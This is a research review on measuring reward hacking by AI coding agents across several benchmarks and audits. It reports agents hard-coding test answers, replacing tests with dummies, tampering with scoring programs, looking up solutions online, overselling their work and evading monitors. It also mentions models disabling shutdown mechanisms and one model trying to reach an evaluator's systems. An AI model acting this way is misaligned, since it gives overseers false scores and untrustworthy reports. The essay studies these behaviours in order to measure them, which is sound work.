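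Another agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. The agent used no exploit. It had written each feature separately, and the parts did not share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate hacking, but it counts in full towards what they call the reward hacking gap. When they inspected programs by hand, deliberate exploits were rare. Missed edge cases and features that failed in combination were much more common.

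An agent can score much lower on hidden tests than on visible ones without cheating. Suppose it fixes its program until all the visible tests pass, and each feature then works in a new combination with probability 0.9. If failures are independent, a hidden test that combines four features passes with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, which is 34 points below the visible pass rate.

Larger programs give features more ways to interact, so this kind of gap should grow with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, and that weaker models had larger gaps. Both results fit ordinary programming failures at least as well as they fit a greater tendency to cheat.

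### Turning a gap into a hack rate

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same team, measures hack rates from gaps between a public score and a private one. Agents spent 100 steps improving a program, guided by the public score. In 43 tasks, the program was a GPU kernel. The public score was the kernel's speed when run alone, and the private score was the speed of a complete training run that used it. Zhao and colleagues counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one, or if the private evaluation failed. By this rule, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations were hacks. In ten algorithm-design tasks, where the public score used only some of the test cases, the rate was 46.8%.

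An honest improvement can fail this test. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of the training time and the agent makes it twice as fast. The whole training run then becomes

1 / (0.98 + 0.02/2) = 1.01

times as fast. A timing error of 1% or 2% could hide the improvement, and the rule would count a hack.

Keeping the best of many candidates also widens the gap between public and private scores. If all the candidates are equally good and their public scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 will look about 1.5 points better than it really is, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points better. The gap should therefore widen somewhat over time even with an honest agent. In the kernel tasks, the share of optimisations with a public improvement exceeded the share with a private one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Luck is unlikely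 to explain all of that increase, but the rule can't separate luck from exploits.

The hack rate also doesn't show the size of the gap. On the kernel tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often, in 70.5% of optimisations, but had the largest average gap. Claude Opus 4.5 hacked most often, in 84.0%, and had the smallest. Which of the two models looks less harmful therefore depends on the measure used.

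*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides the most direct check of how well hidden tests detect hacks. Three coding agents each attempted 154 programming-contest problems in a workspace where they could read and edit most of the tests. The researchers hid up to ten tests per problem, and people reviewed the submissions flagged by hidden tests, file checks or language-model judges.

Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks. Three used heuristics that work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

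The reviewers confirmed 14 hacks in all, most of them on a handful of problems with faulty tests. The hidden tests flagged seven of these hacks, along with an equal number of submissions that were not hacks. Of the seven hacks they did not flag, four passed every visible and hidden test, and three failed even the visible ones.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) avoids the false alarms by having a monitor read each solution and confirm a hack only if it finds copied test values or hard-coded answers. The paper then divides the number of confirmed hacks by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests, on the grounds that a solution that fails them has not exploited anything. This denominator is reasonable for measuring successful hacks, but it would exclude the three failed attempts in EvilGenie.

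Honest failures matter less when a study compares two arms, because they partly cancel if both arms have equally many, but not if the countermeasure also changes how well the agent programs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used the kernel design to compare successive versions of an agent on 38 combinations of kernel and training run, and later versions had a lower hack rate. If they also wrote better kernels, part of that drop could come from fewer honest failures.

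### Hacks that nobody planted

By contrast, a file watcher's flags are reliable, but its log doesn't record hacks that use loopholes it doesn't monitor. Roth and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds. To reduce the number of undetected hacks, they used a version of Terminal Bench in which 28 tasks had been revised after outside review, leaving fewer accidental loopholes.

The lower bound applies only to the modified tasks. Placing an answer sheet in the workspace adds a way to cheat that the original task did not have, and an agent that opens it in 40% of episodes may hack the original task far less often. Rates based on a gap are not lower bounds, because honest failures can push them above the true rate.

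A countermeasure that teaches an agent to avoid folders that look like traps could lower the hack count without reducing the cheating, as could a penalty that teaches it to disguise its hacks from a judge. Planting several kinds of exploit gives some protection. Roth and colleagues planted four in their text games: a file with the answer, a bug in the game's rules and, in two-player games, read access and edit access to the opponent's instructions. Across 12 models, average hack rates were 34.8% for the bug, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for the answer file and 3.8% for editing the instructions. GPT-5.4 mini exploited the bug in 40% of its sequences but never opened an answer file, so the study would have recorded no hacks by that model if the answer file had been the only exploit.

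### Why benchmarks disagree

If agents had a general tendency to cheat, different benchmarks should at least rank them in a similar order. Roth and colleagues tested this by running four of their models on two other benchmarks, EvilGenie and *ImpossibleBench*, with 100 samples each. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to reject 7. Agents are told to follow the specification, so any agent that passes the tests must have cheated. To ensure this, Zhong and colleagues discarded altered tests for real software projects if the known correct solution or the unchanged code could still pass them.

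GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 hacked between 78% and 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks, but none of them exceeded 2% on EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked the most on *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* and the least on ImpossibleBench. Part of that reversal could be chance, because the intervals on the terminal tasks are wide, but chance can't explain the difference between the ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie rates.

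ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie give agents such different opportunities to hack that their hack rates can't be compared directly. ImpossibleBench tasks can't be passed honestly, so any agent that passes has cheated. Most EvilGenie problems have an honest solution, which a capable model can often find. Gabor and colleagues saw lower hack rates in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but warned that these models might hack on harder tasks instead.

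The same method can produce very different hacking rates on different tasks. Zhong and colleagues made the same kind of alteration to tasks from two sources, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of those from real software projects and 2.9% of those from programming contests. The difference was smaller in tests with planted answers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the solution file in 7.2% of its text-game sequences and in 18 of 86 terminal episodes (21%). In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models each attempted 38 research tasks without being told to cheat. They hacked in 30.5% of attempts at tasks built around a research pipeline and in 2.9% of attempts at more specialised tasks. The overall rate for such a benchmark depends heavily on its mix of task types.

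Describing a countermeasure's effect with a single number is risky because a method that works on planted answer files may have no effect on agents that write special cases to satisfy a faulty test.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

A benchmark where agents almost never hack can't show that a countermeasure works, because there are hardly any hacks to prevent. At EvilGenie's 2% hack rate, a control arm of 100 episodes contains two hacks. Even if a countermeasure prevents every hack in the other arm, the result means little, because two hacks distributed at random between two equal arms land in the same arm about half the time. With 100 episodes per arm, the control arm needs at least six hacks before a count of zero in the other arm is significant at the usual 5% level. A benchmark with so few hacks can still reveal a countermeasure that increases hacking, since the rate has plenty of room to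 rise.

The true hack rate can also be slightly above zero when the measured rate is 0%. For the two Claude models with no exploits in Thaman's standard tasks, the upper confidence limit on the hack rate is 1.3%. On harder versions of the same tasks, they hacked in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases.

When the baseline hack rate is near 100%, the agent hacks so readily that a moderate change in its inclination has little effect on the rate. Suppose a countermeasure halves the odds of a hack (the probability of hacking divided by the probability of not hacking). A baseline of 50% falls to 33%, which a study with 100 episodes per arm has a reasonable chance of detecting. A baseline of 98% falls only to 96%, and one of 2% falls to 1%. With 100 episodes per arm, both of these differences are smaller than their standard errors.

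A very strong countermeasure will still have a measurable effect when the starting hack rate is high. On one of ImpossibleBench's four sets of tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's hack rate from 92% to 1%. A high starting rate mainly makes partial improvements hard to detect, whereas no countermeasure can show an improvement if the model almost never hacks to begin with.

Researchers can adjust a benchmark to avoid both. Roth and colleagues made their games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models hacked more. They could also lower the hacking rate by hiding the answer file deeper in the folders or encrypting it. Thaman raised the exploit rate of all 13 models by making the honest solution more laborious without changing the available exploits. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%.

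Researchers have to make the adjustment before the comparison, using trial episodes without the countermeasure. If they keep only the tasks that an agent hacked in the trial, some of those hacks will have been found by chance, and the hack rate will probably drop in the next round even if nothing else changes. They therefore need new episodes both with and without the countermeasure, because if they compared the countermeasure episodes with the trial, they would attribute that drop to the countermeasure.

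## Audits of transcripts where no hack was planted

Planted exploits show how agents behave on tasks that researchers have modified. To learn how often agents hack ordinary tasks, researchers have to search transcripts for exploits that nobody planted. Such an audit usually relies on a judge, sometimes with human reviewers to check its verdicts. The auditors also have to decide whether to count exploits that failed or that the agent abandoned, and which episodes to include in the denominator. Published rates for the Cybench benchmark range from 0.3% to 37.1%, and those decisions account for part of the difference.

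### Partial hacks in multi-hour episodes

Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 episodes of SWE-Marathon. For each episode, a judge examined the instructions, the transcript, the submitted files and the scoring program's output, then gave a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The judge based this score on what the agent's code and commands did, not on how the agent described them.

| Suspicion score | What the judge found | Episodes |
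|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Honest work, or minor anomalies | 1,121 |
| 0.3 to 0.85 | An exploit-like action, such as probing the scoring program or reading a solution file, with no bypass in the submission | 47 |
| 0.85 and above | A deliberate bypass of the checks in the submitted work | 132 |

Every episode that scores 0.3 or more counts as an attempted hack, so the 179 attempted hacks (13.8%) include the 132 shipped hacks (10.2%). None of the shipped hacks earned the reward. If the log-reading agent from the invented case had stopped work after deleting its stored answers, its episode would have scored in the middle band.

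Some agents tampered with the tests or the tools that run them. Others passed off an existing program as their own work, or hard-coded answers to the visible tests. One agent worked for about 25 steps, concluded that doing the task honestly was infeasible, and switched to replacing the tests with dummies. Another took about 1,500 steps, many of them honest, before deciding to write a checker that recognised the test cases instead of applying the specification.

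The models differ enormously.

| Model | Episodes | Attempted | Shipped | Share of attempts shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 90% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% | 65% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 11% |
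| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 10% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 attempted hacks about six times as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but shipped them 52 times as often. The two Claude models together shipped two of their 19 attempts, while GPT-5.5 shipped nearly all of its attempts. The last column is imprecise because the Claude models made so few attempts, but chance can't explain a difference that large.

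The software around the model may also affect reward hacking. In a separate analysis of ten of the tasks, Desai and colleagues attributed 57% of GPT-5.5's failed episodes to reward hacking when it ran in an open-source agent framework, and 24% when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool.

Most suspicion scores are at or near 0, with a second, smaller cluster above 0.85. Few scores fall in between, which Desai and colleagues take as support for treating the labels as nearly binary. The choice of upper threshold has a fairly small effect on the shipped rate, since even lowering it to 0.3 would raise the rate only from 10.2% to 13.8%. But the 47 episodes in the middle, the partial hacks, make up more than a quarter of the episodes the judge flagged, including 17 of the 19 from the two Claude models.

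Clustering is also weak evidence that the judge is right, since a judge can be confidently wrong. The scale combines how far an exploit got with how suspicious the judge is, so a judge that is half sure the submission contains a deliberate bypass has no obvious score to give.

Desai and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the audit finds only exploits that leave evidence in the transcript or set off an alarm in the scoring program. An agent that tunes its program to the visible tests without saying so may do neither. This reasoning accounts for missed hacks but not for honest episodes wrongly flagged as hacks. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of honest episodes, they would make up about 23 of the 179 attempted hacks, and the true rate could be lower than 13.8% unless the judge also missed at least that many hacks.

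The count of zero successful hacks is also uncertain. By the 3/n rule, zero out of 132 is compatible with up to about 2.3% of such hacks succeeding. More importantly, an exploit that passed the scoring program and went undetected by the judge would look like an honest pass, so the audit would not count it.

### Three audits of Cybench

Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Each hides a secret string, called a flag, in a vulnerable system or a file, and an agent passes by submitting the flag. Competitors have posted many of the solutions online, where an agent with internet access can look them up.

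In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, reported that agents solved the challenge by cheating in 0.3% of the centre's Cybench logs. CAISI's detailed account gives four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which implies about 1,300 logs. Several language models reviewed each transcript, and a detection counted if their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. People then confirmed every successful case. This human check makes 0.3% a more secure lower bound than SWE-Marathon's, because it removes most false accusations, so the remaining error is mainly hacks that the reviewers missed.

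A second audit, the Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues (April 2026), covered only transcripts in which the agent had passed. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Meerkat study found 16 cheated solutions out of 464, or 3.4%.

Kouremetis and colleagues' own study, from July 2026, found far more cheating. They ran 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, once under each of three prompts, with a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. The baseline prompt contained nothing about cheating. A judge, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer between them gave each episode one of five labels.

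| Label | Result | Signs of cheating | Baseline episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Passed | No | 132 |
| Cheated pass | Passed | Yes | 78 |
| Cheated failed | Failed or timed out | Yes | 89 |
| Failed | Failed | No | 207, together with timeouts |
| Timeout | Timed out | No | (included above) |

The labels record whether an episode passed separately from whether it involved cheating, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need. Cheating occurred in 78 of the 210 passing episodes (37.1%) and in 167 of all 506 episodes (33.0%). The two rates are similar only by coincidence, since the first excludes failed episodes and the second includes them.

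Kouremetis and colleagues compare these figures with earlier estimates of "0.3–3.4% of traces", but CAISI divided by all logs, while Stein and colleagues divided by successful ones. The figure comparable to CAISI's is the share of all episodes that passed by cheating, 78 out of 506.

| Earlier audit | Rate | Same calculation on the July 2026 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: solutions obtained by cheating, out of all logs | 0.3% | 15.4% |
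| Stein and colleagues: cheated solutions, out of successful transcripts | 3.4% | 37.1% |

Matching the denominators therefore leaves an elevenfold gap in one case and a fiftyfold gap in the other.

Kouremetis and colleagues offer several reasons. They tested more models, looked for a wider range of cheating, and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. They also suggest that other evaluations may have included instructions that discouraged cheating.

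Some of these explain less than they seem to. Counting failed attempts raises the 33.0% but does not affect the 78 cheated passes. Anti-cheating instructions cannot explain CAISI's low figure either, because CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its prompts had not told models to avoid looking up flags or walkthroughs on Cybench.

The tools probably matter more. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents dedicated tools for searching the web and fetching pages, and 161 of the 167 episodes with cheating involved web search. CAISI's agents could also reach the internet, but only by writing commands or Python code. CAISI's models were also older, and only o3 and GPT-5, among the most recent it tested, ever found a solution online.

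The definition of a cheated pass also differs. CAISI counted only solutions that the agent obtained by cheating, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass that showed signs of cheating. A search containing the name of the challenge or competition was enough, even if it found no solution. If an agent searched for a walkthrough, found nothing useful and then solved the challenge honestly, their study would count the pass as cheated and CAISI would count it as honest. There may have been many such passes. When the strictest prompt cut cheated passes from 78 to 11, total passes fell only from 210 to 185, so models could apparently solve many of these challenges without help.

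The "cheated pass" label therefore covers more than successful hacks. Applying both definitions to one set of transcripts would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the tools and models.

An attempt rate depends heavily on the list of forbidden behaviours, as CAISI's logs show. Every model in its analysis guessed a flag at least once from clues in the challenge's wording, and some did so in most of their attempts. No guess was right. Some models could have an attempt rate above 50% if guessing counts as an attempted hack, or close to zero if it doesn't. The categories used by Kouremetis and colleagues don't include guessing.

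### Cheating among successful runs

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 also measures cheating as a share of apparently successful runs. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the result is a lower bound on how often the agent hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in those runs, on tasks that take people many hours. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* gives the figure as 16%.

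This rate indicates how far to trust a success on a hard task. It is a poor measure of how readily an agent cheats, because it also depends on how often the agent succeeds honestly. Suppose an agent passes by cheating in 4 of every 100 episodes, on easy and hard tasks alike. On easy tasks, where it also passes honestly 60 times, 4 of its 64 successes involve cheating, or 6%. On hard tasks, where it passes honestly only 10 times, the share is 4 of 14, or 29%.

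Hacks per success can be a misleading measure of a countermeasure's effect. The rate falls if the countermeasure makes the agent a better programmer without preventing any hacks, because honest successes increase. It may not fall if the countermeasure halves the number of hacks but also makes the agent give up on hard problems. Researchers who report hacks per success should also report hacks per episode.

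Cheating also distorts measurements of an agent's ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same agent framework. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
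|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. Counting them as failures could understate the agent's ability, since an agent that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had been closed. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. The same problem arises when a countermeasure study checks whether the agent still does its job. If the arm without the countermeasure contains more cheating, its honest success rate is harder to determine, and the comparison of ability between the arms depends on how the researchers treat the cheated episodes.

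### Agents in everyday use

Benchmarks have clear scores and deliberately difficult tasks. People who use coding agents at work mostly give them other kinds of tasks, often without any automatic score, so the rate of misbehaviour at work could be quite different.

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 coding agent sessions from a public dataset and from its own staff's work. It looked for two behaviours. In "overselling", the agent gives the user a better picture of its work than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. In "monitor evasion", the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

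Neither behaviour is quite reward hacking, because no program was scoring the agent, but both overlap with it. Deleting a failing test to get code accepted would count as evading a monitor if the agent did it while working in an office, and as reward hacking if it did it in training. The judge also assessed each session at its worst point, which resembles counting attempts. An agent that switched off a check and later restored it still counted as evading the monitor.

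Misconduct counted as "severe" if it was blatant or had serious consequences, and the judge had to answer no when the transcript was ambiguous. A second model then argued for innocence. The 2% figures therefore exclude milder cases and many ambiguous ones.

A bigger difficulty is that the denominator includes many sessions with no test, review or approval step for the agent to evade. If only a fifth of sessions had such a check, the 1.9% would correspond to 9.5% of the sessions in which evasion was possible. A company that added more checks could see its overall rate rise even if its agents became somewhat better at respecting them.

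A single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained many explicit review rules. In an experiment on deployed agents that randomly gave half of the users the countermeasure, all of that user's cases would fall in one arm. With the remaining cases split evenly, that arm would have almost three times as many severe cases as the other, even if the countermeasure did nothing. Such an experiment needs many users and has to treat each user, rather than each session, as one independent observation.

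Transluce also warns against comparing models using these data, because people chose different models for different work. A before-and-after comparison has the same weakness if a new model or feature attracts new kinds of tasks.

Collections of reported incidents provide even less information about rates. For its risk report, METR collected 44 cases in which agents overstepped their instructions, deceived someone or both. The cases came from published documents, private reports by companies and METR's own tests. METR rated each incident for overreach and deceptiveness, which helps show what agents are capable of. But nobody knows how many sessions produced the 44 incidents, so they can't be converted into a hack rate.

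The same is true of complaints that users post online. A hack enters such a collection only if someone notices it, recognises it as cheating and reports it. If the number of reports doubles in a year while the number of sessions triples, the rate of reported hacks has fallen by a third. Reports are more useful for deciding what an audit should look for. Once researchers have described a new type of exploit to a judge, they can search a defined set of transcripts for it and calculate a rate.

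### Attempts or successes

One argument for counting successful hacks is that they do more harm. A successful hack gives a benchmark a false score or a user a program that doesn't work, whereas a blocked one may only waste time. Successes also matter most for training, because training doesn't reinforce a submitted exploit that scores zero.

That second point has an exception when the reward depends only on the final result, because training then usually credits the whole episode. If an agent tries an exploit, drops it and then finishes the task honestly, it earns full reward, and training reinforces the attempt along with the honest work. A count of successful hacks would leave that episode out.

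The argument for counting attempts is that a hack's success depends partly on the environment, while researchers who test a training method or a prompt want to know about the agent. An agent that tries to cheat and fails may succeed in a less secure environment. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such a case. AISI had accidentally made a security task impossible to solve, and a model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, so a count of successful hacks would leave it out, but AISI believes that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

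Attempts are also more common than successes, so a reduction in attempts is easier to detect. On SWE-Marathon, a study that counted only successes would record zero both with and without the countermeasure.

However, attempts are harder to define. Anyone can inspect a bypass in the submitted work, but an "exploit-like action" can be as slight as opening a file, and the agent's purpose may be unclear. The flag guesses CAISI found were common and harmless, so a countermeasure that eliminated them would greatly reduce the number of attempts without preventing any false scores.

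Attempts also depend on more than the agent's inclination to hack. METR believes that the evaluation's prompts and the exact wording of the task influence how often it detects cheating. An agent can stop once an exploit works but may try several more if its exploits keep failing, so closing loopholes could increase the number of attempted hacks. The share of episodes with at least one attempt is less sensitive to this, which is another reason to prefer it.

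The word "successful" also needs a definition. AISI found that every model it tested attempted to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations, yet it says that, as far as it knows, no model has successfully cheated in its published results. It means that staff reviewed the transcripts and caught the cheating before publication. An exploit could still have passed the scoring program. In training, the scoring program's result is the one that matters, because no person reads most episodes before the agent receives its reward.

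The shipped rate is probably the best main measure when a countermeasure is supposed to change the agent, because it leaves out idle curiosity and exploits that the agent withdrew but still includes hacks that a well-built scoring program caught. The attempted rate should be reported alongside it. Claude Opus 4.7's shipped rate of 0.5% and attempted rate of 5% suggest that it sometimes explores an exploit but usually decides against it or can't make it work. Reading the ten transcripts would help determine which.

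When the countermeasure is a hardened environment, researchers need the success rate too. The successful rate is the product of three quantities:

successful rate = attempted rate × share of attempts shipped × share of shipped hacks that earn the reward.

For SWE-Marathon, this is

179/1,300 × 132/179 × 0/132 = 13.8% × 74% × 0% = 0%.

Hardening acts mainly on the last factor. Before releasing SWE-Marathon, its maintainers used agents to search for loopholes and fixed 12 exploits. They also added checks that set a task's reward to zero when they detect tampering. Six of the tasks ran without internet access, but this did little to deter hacking because all the exploits that Desai and colleagues found targeted files and programs on the agent's own machine.

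Suppose that half of the 132 shipped hacks would have earned the reward without these defences. The success rate would have been 66 out of 1,300, or 5.1%, and the defences would have cut it to zero. The attempted rate could have been 13.8% in both cases. (SWE-Marathon has no unprotected version for comparison, so the 5.1% is only an illustration.)

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. Its scoring program restores the original tests before grading, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. In CAISI's logs, five models edited them anyway. A report that listed only successful hacks would show that this loophole was closed, but not that agents were still trying to use it.

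## Cases where readers disagree about what counts

Editing a test file isn't always a hack, because some tests are wrong. Gabor and colleagues point out that an agent's repair of a faulty test, made so that every correct answer passes, may be harmless or even useful. Two careful readers could agree on everything that happened in such an episode and still label it differently.

Readers disagree about what counts as reward hacking because the task's rule or the agent's intent is unclear, or because the transcript lacks the evidence to settle the question. Researchers can fix an unclear rule by choosing one, and can often prevent missing evidence by keeping better records, but unclear intent is harder to resolve.

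### Unclear rules

One EvilGenie problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input its test accepts only the pair (20250126, 1), although a vast number of other pairs are equally correct. Suppose an agent writes a program that solves the problem for every input, then adds a special case that returns the expected pair. One reader will see a hard-coded answer, which looks like the plainest kind of cheating, while another will see a correct program that works around a broken test.

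Gabor and colleagues call a problem ambiguous if its tests reject valid answers or contradict the problem statement. Nine of their 154 problems are ambiguous.

| Agent | Hacks on 145 unambiguous problems | Hacks on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44%) |
| Claude Code | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33%) |
| Gemini CLI | 1 (0.7%) | 2 (22%) |
| All three | 5 of 435 (1.1%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

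Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is very large. Some of these problems are almost impossible to pass honestly, so agents have more reason to hack and readers have more reason to excuse the hacking. When GPT-5 judged the submissions from Codex and Claude Code, it disagreed with the human reviewers on one of 290 submissions for unambiguous problems and four of 18 for ambiguous ones. Gabor and colleagues think one could reasonably defend nearly all of GPT-5's verdicts on the ambiguous problems. In one disputed type of case, the agent calculated the right answer and hard-coded only the number of decimal places the test required, which the reviewers accepted as honest.

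The rules can be unclear even when the tests are sound. On 30 of the 145 unambiguous problems, Claude Code submitted a heuristic, such as a program that solves small inputs correctly and returns 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify heuristics as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting them as hacks would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%, but Codex's only from 0.7% to 1.4%.

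### Unclear intent

Suppose the log-reading agent had submitted its stored answers and told the user, "I couldn't reach the target, so I saved the results for the three sample logs. Other logs will be no faster." Readers who think of hacking as deception would call this honest, but those who think of it as an unearned score would call it a hack if the sample logs determined the reward, since a scoring program doesn't read the agent's explanation.

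The choice between these definitions can change a hack rate about sixfold. In the BaitBench study, both judges labelled 681 of 1,258 runs as reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote in those runs. In 113 the agent questioned whether its method was valid, and in another 291 it identified the shortcut but presented it as a success. The hack rate is therefore 54% if only the submission matters, 32% if the agent must also have identified the shortcut or questioned its method in writing, and 9% if it must have questioned its method.

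Some researchers argue that intent can't be read from a transcript, because a cheating agent and a confused one can issue the same commands. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. This looks like sabotage but could be a mistake, and the developer would need a different remedy for each. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes real cases, including models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while working on maths problems. This looked like self-preservation until Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced it to confusion. They also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its environment as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences.

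An investigator can test for confusion by rerunning the agent with clearer instructions, since a confused agent should then behave differently, but the answer may still be uncertain. In a comment on *Why did my model do that?*, one of its authors wrote that confusion was consistent with all the evidence about o3's behaviour but "far from conclusive" as an explanation.

A study can score acts instead of intentions. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested countermeasures on EvilGenie's nine ambiguous problems. Under a rule registered before the analysis, an episode counted as a hack if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed the test files, whatever its reasons. BaitBench's instructions for judges also left out intent. A submission counted as hacking even if ordinary optimisation had led the agent to a solution that did well only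 on the public test set.

For comparing two arms, the reply seems right to me in substance, though it has a cost.

Researchers need to know whether the countermeasure made the acts rarer, which they can measure without knowing why the agent acted. But ignoring the agent's reasons means that some defensible acts count as hacks. Across Gomez's four main conditions, 193 episodes counted as hacks, and in 70 of them the agent had edited a test file but still submitted a correct solution. A reader who cares only about the outcome would count only the other 123.

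The measured improvement also depends on which acts count as hacking. Gomez's strongest countermeasure combined a written policy against hacking with a tool for reporting broken tests. In 360 episodes per condition, it cut hard-coding from 50 episodes to 4 (92%), but test-file edits only from 35 to 15 (57%).

Rules that depend on what the agent admits are riskier, because a countermeasure can change what the agent admits without changing what it does. Prasad and colleagues compared matched runs with and without a prompt that warned against shortcuts. In the 238 pairs where the agent hacked both times, it explicitly questioned its method in 9.7% of runs without the warning and 26.5% of runs with it. A rule that required such an admission would have made the warning appear to nearly triple hacking in those pairs.

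### Missing evidence

In BaitBench, the agent can open the file containing the answers to the public test set, but is allowed to use it only through the scoring program. On the coin-flip task, agents often read the answers directly to compare candidate models. BaitBench instructed its judges to treat this as a process concern rather than reward hacking if the submitted program did not exploit the answers and scored near chance on the hidden set. SWE-Marathon's judge might well have recorded the same behavior as an attempted hack.

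The submitted code may not show whether the forbidden answers made a difference. For example, an agent could try 50 models, keep the one that best matches the forbidden answers, and submit an ordinary-looking program. A reader could learn how the agent chose only from the transcript, provided it includes the comparison.

An evaluation can also fail to give readers the evidence they need. EvilGenie's judges saw the problem and the submitted code but not the tests. One problem had a test with a wrong expected answer, and some agents added special logic to reproduce that answer. To a judge who couldn't see the test, that logic could look like an honest mistake, and GPT-5 missed both hacks of this kind.

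METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reports that access to the agent's written reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, probably because an attempted hack shows up in the code. METR cautions that the dataset has few natural examples and that many of the prompted ones are obvious. The reasoning could still help a reader understand why the agent did something.

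### Measuring agreement

If hacks are rare, two readers who label almost everything honest will agree on most episodes even if they never flag the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, gives the standard formula,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of episodes on which the readers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same overall rate of flagging but placed the flags at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

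BaitBench's two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of all runs, for a kappa of 0.872. On the coin-flip task, they agreed on 86.4%. Claude flagged 11.7% of those runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0%, so the agreement expected by chance is

0.117 × 0.210 + 0.883 × 0.790 = 0.72,

and kappa is (0.864 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or about 0.51. The published figure is 0.52, and the small difference probably comes from a few runs that a judge labelled "unclear".

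Prasad and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the judges' different thresholds for noise. The smallest version of the task has only 20 public test rows. A program that guesses at random will get at least 13 of them right about 13% of the time, and the best of ten such programs will score about 67% on average. One judge can classify a score of 65% as luck and another can classify it as overfitting to the public answers, because their instructions set no minimum gap. The disagreements fit this explanation, since GPT-5.4 flagged 47 runs that Claude did not, while Claude flagged only eight that GPT-5.4 did not.

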